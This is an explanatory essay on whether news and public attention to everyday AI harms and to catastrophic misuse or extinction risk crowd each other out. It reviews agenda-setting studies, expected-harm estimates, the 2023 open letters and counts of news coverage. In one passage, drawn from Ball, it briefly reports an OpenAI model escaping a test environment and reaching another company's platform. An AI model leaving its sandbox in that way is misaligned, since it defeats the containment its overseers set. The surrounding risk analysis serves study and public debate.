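# Everyday AI harms, catastrophic misuse and the competition for public attention

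## Everyday AI harms, catastrophic misuse and three kinds of attention

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm on very different scales. A shopper might buy a poor vacuum cleaner because a language model, a program that generates text, wrote a glowing fake review of it. Each loss like this is small, but many shoppers suffer one. At the other extreme, a person with some training in biology could use AI to help make a dangerous virus, release it and start an epidemic. No known epidemic has begun this way, but one that did could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

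Some critics argue that stories about frequent, familiar harms such as fake reviews take up news space and public concern that a rarer and far worse danger, such as an epidemic, needs. Others argue nearly the opposite, that talk of human extinction draws concern away from what AI does to people now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this second argument the distraction hypothesis. Both arguments assume that attention is scarce and that one subject takes it from another. That may be false, and testing it requires specifying which risks and which kind of attention people mean.

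### Four terms for the risks

An *everyday harm* is a harm that AI already causes often and that does limited damage in each case, such as a fake review or a false news summary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, lists documented cases in which AI systems cited non-existent precedents in legal briefs, told bereaved passengers about reduced fares that did not exist, and gave inaccurate medical information.

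*Catastrophic misuse* is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause mass death or very large damage, for example through a biological or cyber attack. Criminals already use AI in ordinary hacking, but that misuse is too small in scale to count as catastrophic. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The difficulty is that useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. A Google DeepMind researcher quoted in Chivers (2026), *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, said that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon. However, *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, notes that quite a few scientists think existing measures are enough.

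*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. It can happen without a human attacker. *Existential risk* is the risk that humanity goes extinct or its prospects are permanently ruined. Either misuse or loss of control could in principle cause such an outcome.

Much of the available data concerns existential risk, which makes it easy to quote the wrong number. In a well-known 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. An engineered epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be a catastrophe, but it would fall far short of the outcome described in the survey, so the 5% figure is almost no help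 in estimating how likely such an attack is.

Writers often sort AI risks into "near-term" and "long-term" instead. These labels work badly because catastrophic misuse may also happen soon. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put 24 AI risks to 272 experts in a Delphi study, a survey in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21.0% chance that weapons and cyberattacks involving AI would do catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average estimate for false information that AI spreads by accident was 12.8%. Both estimates cover the same five years, so the "near-term" label doesn't distinguish between these risks. A harm's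 topic doesn't settle whether it is everyday either, since one wrong news summary is an everyday harm, but the experts evidently thought false information could also do catastrophic harm.

The percentages call for caution. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower numbers, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for a far stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. The narrower point about timing holds despite these doubts. A biological attack that happens next year and leaves most of humanity alive does not fit well into the usual split between "immediate" and "existential" risks.

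### From the newsroom to the legislature

Attention can also be divided into three kinds. The *media agenda* consists of the subjects newsrooms cover, the *public agenda* of the subjects people call important, and the *policy agenda* of the subjects lawmakers and officials work on. A danger can rank high on one agenda and low on another. For example, officials may work for years on a threat that newspapers rarely mention.

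The best-known finding about how these agendas connect comes from the 1968 US presidential campaign. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly chosen a candidate. They asked each voter what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied nearly all of the town's political news, and separated major items from minor ones by length and position. The correlation between the weight campaign issues had in the news and the weight voters gave them was 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

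McCombs and Shaw took their hypothesis from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Researchers have since used the term agenda-setting for this effect on how important people consider a subject, as distinct from their opinions about it.

These high correlations come from one town, a few weeks and a handful of broad issues such as foreign policy and law and order. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove agenda-setting. Editors and voters might have reacted to the same events, or editors might have printed what their readers already cared about. McCombs and Shaw found the first explanation implausible because few voters see a presidential campaign except through the news. Other studies had found that journalists and audiences disagree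 sharply about what makes news, which counts against the second.

The argument about second-hand knowledge applies to some AI risks more than others. Hardly anyone has experienced a biological attack, so people have to learn about that danger from the media, fiction or one another. But people encounter chatbots' mistakes on their own phones, so if the public worries about everyday harms, news coverage may be only part of the reason.

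Later research gave stronger evidence for the causal claim. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2017) summarised an experiment in which mostly small news outlets published stories on chosen policy areas. On the first day after publication, social media posts in the relevant area rose by 19.4% compared with an ordinary week. Twitter posts are a weak measure of concern, but in this experiment the stories came before the rise in posts. KU News' *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (2018) describes a study of 16 nations that linked the strength of the effect to people's age and education and to a country's economic development and media freedom.

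Two AI risks are also more closely related than foreign policy and law and order are. Both are aspects of a single issue, AI, and the question is which aspect people see. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how the field moved from studying the prominence of whole issues to studying the prominence of their attributes. The Chapel Hill result therefore supports the general idea that coverage shapes concern, but it only loosely supports any particular claim about fake reviews and bioweapons.

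A largely separate body of research studies how issues reach the policy agenda. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, observe that media scholars usually study the public agenda and individual people, while policy scholars study the policymaking agenda and whole political systems. News coverage can reach lawmakers without first changing voters' minds. Van Aelst (2014), in *Media, political agendas and public policy*, argues that the media connect politicians, the public and other actors, and let them respond to one another on a limited number of core issues. If that number is limited, it is at least plausible that subjects compete, but this does not establish that two AI risks compete for the same place.

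### Expected harm

To say that a risk gets too little attention, one needs some idea of how much it deserves. The usual starting point is expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity:

expected harm = probability × severity

Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of an event that kills 100,000 people. The expected harm is 0.01 × 100,000, or 1,000 deaths a year, which is the average over a very long period. Nobody dies in 99 years out of 100, but the chance of at least one such event in a decade is almost 10%. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises ranking risks by their likelihood-weighted impact and matching prevention effort to expected harm.

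*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, contains a calculation of this kind. It supposes that AI lets many more people with a science degree make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic from a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing those deaths by the rise in probability gives an average of roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The calculation attributes only the increase in harm to AI, because someone could attempt an attack without it.

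The same formula applies to everyday harms, where the probability is close to one and a small loss is repeated many times. If fake reviews cost ten million people $20 each per year (again an invented figure), the harm is $200 million a year. Comparing that with deaths requires a dollar value for a life, which is about $8 million based on the figures in the bioterrorism report. At that value, the 1,000 expected deaths in the example amount to about $8 billion, or about forty times the cost of the reviews. Anyone who rejects that value, or thinks lost trust matters more than lost money, will get a different ratio.

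Critics can fairly object that the probabilities are guesses. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 specialists and forecasters with strong track records for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, with or without AI. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the median expert's yearly figure for a similar event in an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. But the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, which in the invented example would mean anywhere from 5 to 1,000 expected deaths a year.

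The respondents had not shown much skill on a related question either, when they predicted the result of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with access to language models would complete the three core tasks. The actual figure was 5.2%, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. After learning this, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of an outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell to 0.2% and the range of answers narrowed. So these guesses do respond to evidence, although the trial used models from mid-2025 and cannot establish what later models can do.

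Defenders of the method reply that anyone who ignores a risk also assumes a probability for it. Suppose an editor ranks the event that kills 100,000 people below a harm that reliably kills ten people a year. If the ranking is based on expected deaths, the editor has assumed that the event's yearly probability is below 1 in 10,000. That might be right, since at least a quarter of the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed gave an even lower figure for their outbreak. Under this argument, sceptics have to defend a low probability, but the argument isn't evidence for a high one. It also applies only to people who rank risks by expected harm, and an editor may pass over a danger simply because nothing new has happened.

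Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for better data, they may leave people exposed.

### Unequal, out of proportion, or crowded out

Complaints about attention to AI often fail to distinguish three claims. Inequality means that one risk gets more attention than another. Disproportion means that a risk has an *attention gap*, a difference between the attention it gets and the attention its expected harm would justify. *Crowding out* means that more attention to one subject has caused a fall in attention to another. Inequality and disproportion can each occur without crowding out, and crowding out might even be welcome if the subject that lost attention had been getting too much.

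Counting is enough to show that attention is unequal. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered online articles from six countries, used a language model to pick out those reporting effects of AI, and sorted the negative effects into categories of risk. The categories in such work need careful checking because a heading such as "malicious actors and misuse" can cover both a petty scam and a weapon, and a count under that heading can't be used to compare the two.

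Disproportion is much harder to show, since it requires an estimate of expected harm for each risk as well as a count of stories. Suppose newspapers print ten stories about everyday harms for every one about catastrophic misuse. Whether that is too many depends on the ratio of the expected harms, and forecasts for a single kind of outbreak differ by a factor of 200 even within the middle half of respondents. It also depends on a value judgement about whether coverage should be proportional to expected harm. ISO 31000 ties prevention to expected harm, but that doesn't mean news coverage should follow the same rule. Readers can use a story about fake reviews right away, but there may be nothing they can do about a story on pathogens.

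Shares of coverage can mislead as evidence of crowding out. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories on everyday harms and 10 on catastrophic misuse in one year, then 200 and 10 in the next. The share about catastrophic misuse drops from 9% to 5%, but the number of stories about it stays the same. Even a fall from 10 stories to 5 would prove little, because a war or an election might have taken the space. Researchers have to show what would have happened to coverage of one subject if coverage of the other had not risen. They can run an experiment, or they can look for a sudden surge in coverage of one subject that is unrelated to the other and see whether coverage of the other then falls.

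Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about existential threats from AI, others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, or how likely and how serious those harms would be. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent drop in the ratings of immediate harms among people who had read about existential threats. Such a drop would have been evidence of crowding out. The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading, not the choices of editors and lawmakers. They also tested only whether existential threats displace present harms. Finding out whether a steady supply of stories about fake reviews makes people worry less about a biological attack would need a separate experiment.

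## The dispute over which AI risk distracts from which

The distraction hypothesis was nearly a decade old when Hoes and Gilardi tested it. Crawford and Calo (2016) gave an early version in Nature, after helping to organise four White House workshops on the future of AI. They wrote that hospitals, courts, lenders and employers were already using AI systems, yet researchers had no agreed method for assessing their effects on people over time. One of their examples was software that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but recommended sending people with asthma home, despite their high risk. The hospital automatically sent asthma patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records among patients who needed further care.

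Public debate was mostly about hypothetical situations, especially a machine intelligent enough to rule or destroy humanity. Crawford and Calo called such thought experiments valuable but insufficient, and asked funders to invest much more in studying the systems people already used. They said fears about the future were distracting researchers, but gave no figures on how researchers spent their time or money.

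Crawford was blunter in a newspaper article quoted by Baum (2016), calling superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum replied that short-term and long-term problems are too closely connected to be rivals, and that AI researchers could work on both if they stopped prizing technology for its own sake. Nature's editors had been friendlier to long-term worries earlier that year. According to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?*, they defended the "legitimate concerns" of a group that included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking after a think tank gave the group a mock "Luddite award".

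The charge spread among academics well before chatbots became popular. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars complained that the dominant stories, in which AI either takes over or solves everything, distract the public from what the technology can currently do. They thought stories about everyday life got less attention because they were less sensational and brought in less advertising. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied scholars' beliefs about these stories and not the stories themselves. They also did not interview the public that the stories had supposedly distracted.

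### The open letters of 2023

The dispute intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May. The most alarming passages concerned "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity and the loss of control of civilisation. But the institute also raised propaganda and the automation of jobs, and it proposed watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes.

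The first work in the letter's notes was a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", and its authors objected to the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with the proposal on watermarks but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed it. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which they listed as exploited workers and stolen data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This was an overstatement, since the institute had written about propaganda and watermarks. Their stronger objection was that describing AI systems as powerful minds shifts responsibility from the companies that build the systems to the systems themselves.

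The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive challenges" and pointed to the institute's support for the European Union's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories, among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wanted the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that governments and industry had to face this danger while also addressing immediate ones such as misinformation. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day, distinguishes importance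 from urgency. It argues that war in Ukraine had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat and that climate change had very likely begun. It adds that if the industry leaders who signed believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they ought to shut down their data centres.

In late June Nature's editors joined in with an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its main accusations, quoted by the philosopher Price (2024) in *Big bang, low bar*, were that doomsday talk is like "a magician's sleight of hand" and that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

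### What the argument assumes

Together, these criticisms form an argument with three premises. The first is that attention to AI is limited, so any attention extinction gets is taken from present harms. The second is that extinction is speculative, while present harms are documented. The third is that AI companies gain from talk of extinction, which helps explain why there is so much of it and gives people a reason to distrust it. Few critics rely on all three premises, and each can be true or false without the others.

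The distraction argument requires the total attention given to AI to be roughly fixed, which doesn't follow from everyone's attention being limited. If a warning about extinction attracts people who would otherwise have been reading about football, present harms need not lose any attention. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, thought the critics were assuming, "absurdly", that people cannot worry about two things at once.

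Worries about a technology may reinforce each other. A person who learns of one danger of AI has little reason to conclude that its other dangers are smaller, and may find them easier to believe. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, reported that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, used the letter to press member states to act faster on its principles for AI ethics. The institute had an obvious interest in saying so, and this was a single case from the days after the letter, but it is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, later said publicly that he had been wrong. He distinguished between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that influence policy, and thought that neither had happened.

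This reply works better for opinions than for budgets. People can easily worry about two risks at once, but a grant spent on one can't also be spent on the other. Price concedes that time and money are finite and that someone has to choose. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern about immediate harms, but that finding doesn't address Crawford and Calo's complaint about research funding.

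Price argues that in risk management, the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He does not try to show that extinction is likely. His rule follows from the formula for expected harm. Suppose a government investigates any danger that would kill at least ten people a year on average. An accident that kills 100 people meets that threshold if its yearly probability is 10%. An event that kills all eight billion people meets it at a yearly probability of about 1 in 800 million.

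Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that seals in the booster rockets might fail in cold weather, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100. Price suggests that the acceptable risk for AI that might threaten the human species is at most that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. The comparison is loose because nobody has settled what corresponds to a single flight. It could be one new model, one year of use or the entire development of the technology.

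One objection to the rule, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could stop any project by alleging a large enough disaster, however improbable. Price accepts the point in general but thinks it irrelevant here, because the probabilities that leading AI scientists give are far from tiny. Another objection is that these probabilities have no statistical basis. Price replies that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that decisions under uncertainty often have to rest on experts' judgement. He adds that the burden of proof is unequal, because wrongly dismissing a real catastrophe does far more harm than studying an imaginary one.

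That asymmetry holds for research, but it weakens as the proposed response becomes more drastic. A research group wastes little if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but a ban on a useful technology could sacrifice a great deal, so it should require better evidence. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* lists some of the drastic responses proposed, including computer surveillance and the closure of open-source models. Price's rule also gives somebody a good reason to look into a small chance of disaster, but a much weaker reason to put that chance on the front page every week. Price has a stake in the matter, since he co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk and signed the pause letter.

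Some critics go further and call extinction a fantasy, including Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argue, in part, that language models cannot reason and resemble enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives random answers to questions. That argument looks much weaker now than when they made it. The business professor Ethan Mollick, who also wants less talk of apocalypse, calls AI "a superhuman researcher at this point" in an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. But the case for attending to wrongful arrests and wage theft does not depend on how capable AI is, so Hanna and Bender would lose little by dropping the claim.

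**Company interests.** Hanna and Bender also give the fullest account of how talk of catastrophe might serve companies. In their account, executives sign statements about extinction and hint at it before Congress, then make "toothless" voluntary promises about the most serious risks. People who fear extinction cite impressive research from corporate laboratories as evidence, but outsiders cannot check it because the companies withhold their training data. Regulators end up considering imaginary scenarios while employers use software to underpay workers. Hanna and Bender later expanded the case into a book, which they describe in *Beyond the Hype* as exploring whose interests hype serves.

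Other writers name different benefits. The Columbia Journalism Review reports the view that industry leaders exaggerate the threat to sound both all-powerful and responsible. Gizmodo (2023) noted that light rules can be good for business and give firms an excuse when critics complain, as in the oil and gas industry. These explanations are plausible, but they make the accusation hard to refute. If a company serves its own interests whether it fights regulation or asks for it, neither action is evidence of its motives. A better test is whether the rules a company requests would hurt its business. A six-month halt to training would have, but the company heads who signed the later statement on extinction committed to nothing specific.

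People outside the companies also give these warnings. The statement's signatories included professors who study pandemics and climate change, but not Meta's leaders. Freethink instead blames wealthy donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. It says these donors funded hundreds of organisations that warn about existential risk, and that some of the people involved want governments to ban private AI development. It is hard to see how such a ban would serve the companies. Each account could be right about some of the people giving the warnings, but neither fits all of them.

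A warning can be true whatever the motive behind it, as Price's discussion of whistleblowers implies. Decision-makers should ignore attacks on a messenger's motives unless those motives affect the messenger's credibility. Hanna and Bender have a fair point that they do when a company alone holds the evidence. But Hanna and Bender do not show what regulators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, so they have not established that warnings that serve a company's interests actually drew regulators away from everyday harms.

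### The opposite charge

Far fewer people have argued in print that attention to everyday harms leaves too little for catastrophic ones, and those who come close usually do so in passing. The Center for AI Safety introduced its statement by saying that people increasingly discuss a broad range of urgent risks from AI, and that "even so, it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe. Gizmodo quotes Hendrycks as saying that the organisers did not want to push for a menu of 30 possible interventions, because that "dilutes the message". He was talking about campaigning and didn't blame everyday harms, but he did assume that a message weakens when it includes too much.

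People who fear extinction make blunter versions of this argument in online discussion. One is that a long list of worries invites opponents to attack the weakest and ignore the rest. Another is that disputes over AI ethics have made some American politicians suspicious of the word "safety", so people who want to talk about extinction struggle to get a hearing. Both claims may be true, but the evidence for them is anecdotal. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, attacks people who dismiss AI's destructive power and calls for aggressive regulation, but he is objecting to denial of the risk, not to excessive attention to everyday harms such as fake reviews.

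Nearly all of these complaints are about extinction, and catastrophic misuse has no settled place in the dispute. Hendrycks listed "malicious use" among the immediate risks, alongside misinformation. Price and Connelly likewise called the use of language models to develop weapons of mass destruction a near-term threat, and added that people notice such threats only if they follow the latest developments in AI. If so, interest in advanced AI might draw attention to biological attacks. The Future of Life Institute also pointed to misuse when it defended its letter against the charge of hype, citing researchers who showed in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons.

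Freethink reads this less charitably, arguing that people who used to warn of extinction have switched to "catastrophic dual-use" because it is more persuasive. Some may have, but the evidence that AI could help someone make a pathogen doesn't depend on who used to warn about superintelligence. A reader who rejects every story of a machine takeover still has to judge that evidence separately.

### Attempts to join the camps

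Several scholars have argued that the two sides are quarrelling over a false choice. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made this case in 2019, and Price quotes their main reason, that technology shows "strong path dependence", meaning that decisions made now limit those available later. A country that builds no institutions to audit hiring software, for example, will have none to adapt when it needs to audit something more dangerous. Price and Connelly add that if apps designed to be addictive worsen a mental health crisis, people will be less able to deal with every other threat.

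Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects come, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Their distinction explains why AI-assisted bioterrorism fits neither label, because it might come soon and without any great advance in AI, yet it is uncertain and extreme. Two people can therefore agree about its timing and still disagree about whether to work on it.

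Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a more practical proposal in 2021. They borrowed from legal theory the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons without settling their deeper disagreement. Someone worried about biased lending and someone worried about weapons could both back independent audits of AI models. Such agreement is possible only where one measure serves both purposes. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, does nothing about fake reviews. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher also tried to settle the dispute in 2023, and Price cites them in support of a joined-up approach that avoids inefficient specialisation. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued much the same for a general audience in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, accepting that the doomsday risks are real but insisting that people should discuss present harms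 too.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, goes furthest in merging the two subjects. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society's institutions until a further shock causes collapse. On this view, a false news summary misleads its reader and also slightly damages public trust, so some everyday harms belong in the estimate of existential risk. No one can yet estimate how much they add, so the theory gives a reason to take both kinds of harm seriously but little help to an official who can fund only one programme.

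### The charge returns in autumn 2026

The argument continued after these proposals. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone, several company heads called for a slowdown, and critics again complained of distraction. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) made the familiar argument that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. Four other critics reached similar conclusions for different reasons.

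The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the forecast is wrong. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 and argued that a constant focus on it had made matters worse, when AI was already causing harm. He still defended Coxon against personal smears and valued Coxon's account of what people inside the companies believe. Marcus signed the pause letter in 2023, so he hardly dismisses the dangers of advanced AI.

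The science writer Philip Ball largely blames journalists. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and others are sincere but complains that interviewers do not press them. When another Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, nobody seemed curious how he had arrived at the figure. Ball says the same of utopian claims, such as the forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about ten years. He also takes up Gebru and colleagues' point about responsibility. When an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and reached another company's platform, reporters wrote that it had "gone rogue", although engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and left it a route to the internet. Ball's longer essay, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has set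 the terms of debate for years. He wants journalists to ask harder questions, which would improve coverage of extinction without necessarily reducing it.

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of existential risk gave executives a convenient way to avoid discussing data centres and AI in classrooms, just as opposition to both was growing across party lines. Her objection is political, and she is not much concerned with whether the executives believe their warnings. The timing is suggestive, but she wrote within days of the warnings and could not yet know whether that opposition would weaken. She also mentions that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which counts against the theory that such talk attracts investment, though share prices fall for many reasons.

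Mollick agrees with the people who give the warnings that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse". But he told Mills in November that it is "stealing all the attention" from choices people could still make, such as whether employers use AI to assist workers or to replace them, and whether it damages schools or becomes a tutor for every child. He fears that if the panic is all about extinction, nobody will be able to talk about anything else. This is strictly a claim about crowding out, so it could be true even if the risk of extinction is real and the executives are sincere. Mollick gave no figures, but researchers could check part of his claim by counting stories about AI in jobs and schools before and after the September warnings.

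## How much AI news each kind of risk gets

Several research groups have counted AI news stories, though none set out to compare coverage of everyday harms with coverage of catastrophic misuse. They use content analysis, which means collecting articles, sorting them into categories by fixed rules and reporting the share in each. The shares depend heavily on which articles the researchers include and how they define the categories, so it helps to follow one study from start to finish.

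### From 921,057 links to 12,385 articles

The six-country study by Allaham and colleagues covers January 2022 to October 2024. They chose 40 search terms, such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition", from frequent phrases in New York Times articles about AI and in news reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. They then searched for these terms in GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world, and found 921,057 links to English-language articles from outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa.

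The researchers kept only the links to outlets on an established list of news sources, to remove press releases and news aggregators. This left 178,172 links, but their software could download only 31,252 of the articles, or 17.5%, because the others had disappeared or were behind paywalls and registration pages. The sample therefore leans towards free news. It also leans towards business news, since Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC supplied 30% of the American articles in the final sample, which may have raised the share of stories about jobs and markets.

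GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then labelled each of the 31,252 articles by whether it described any effect of AI, good or bad, and 20,935 did. Next, it wrote a one-sentence summary of every negative effect in those articles, which produced 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles. Finally, it put each summary into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks.

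The researchers checked a sample from each step by hand. On the first step, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.82 against their own labels for 300 articles. F1 falls with both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The summaries were satisfactory for 48 of 50 articles, and the model scored 0.90 on the final sorting. These results are good, but the instructions are hard to verify because the prompt in the paper's appendix lists 32 categories, while the repository lists seven.

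Each percentage in the study is the number of articles that report a harm in one category, divided by the number that report any harm. An article can report harms in several categories, so the American shares add up to about 152%. The percentages exclude articles that mention no harm, which makes every risk look more prominent than it is in AI news as a whole. Malicious use, for example, appears in 33% of the 12,385 articles that report a harm but in 13% of the 31,252 that the researchers downloaded.

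### Results by country and political leaning

In American outlets, 37.3% of the articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes job losses, inequality and data centres' energy use. Malicious use came second at 31.1%. Misinformation, which in this scheme mainly means false information that AI spreads without anyone intending it, appeared in 19.5%.

| Share of articles (%) | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
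|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
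| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Number of articles | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

Malicious use got the most coverage in four of the six countries, and socioeconomic harm got the most in the United States and South Africa. The differences between countries were statistically significant in every category except privacy. The figures for the smallest samples are weak evidence about a whole country's press. The Jerusalem Post supplied 71% of the Israeli articles, and the Daily Maverick supplied 72% of the South African ones.

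Some national differences may also have little to do with AI. North American readers may get more warnings about AI largely because their news is more negative in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 that only mentioned it or had matched the search by accident, all from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. In their statistical model, a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects had a 40.8% chance. North American AI stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary lesson, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman accounted for tone.

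Allaham and colleagues also grouped the American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% of articles from left-leaning ones, but less often in outlets nearer the centre. Socioeconomic harm appeared in 25.7% of articles from right-leaning outlets, compared with 35% to 40% in every other group. Right-leaning outlets supplied under 6% of the American articles, and about three-quarters of those came from three websites.

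Many stories about AI misuse in right-leaning outlets accused governments or companies of using AI to promote left-wing views or suppress conservative ones, so the outlets' coverage of misuse doesn't show that they worry more about terrorists using AI. Left-leaning outlets wrote about AI that spread extremist content and baseless claims of voter fraud.

### Scams and weapons in one category

The category "malicious actors and misuse" has three parts: disinformation, surveillance and propaganda on a large scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; and fraud, scams and other cheating, including students' plagiarism. A fake review would most naturally count as fraud. The study's main flaw for comparing everyday harms with catastrophic misuse is that this category includes both scams and weapons.

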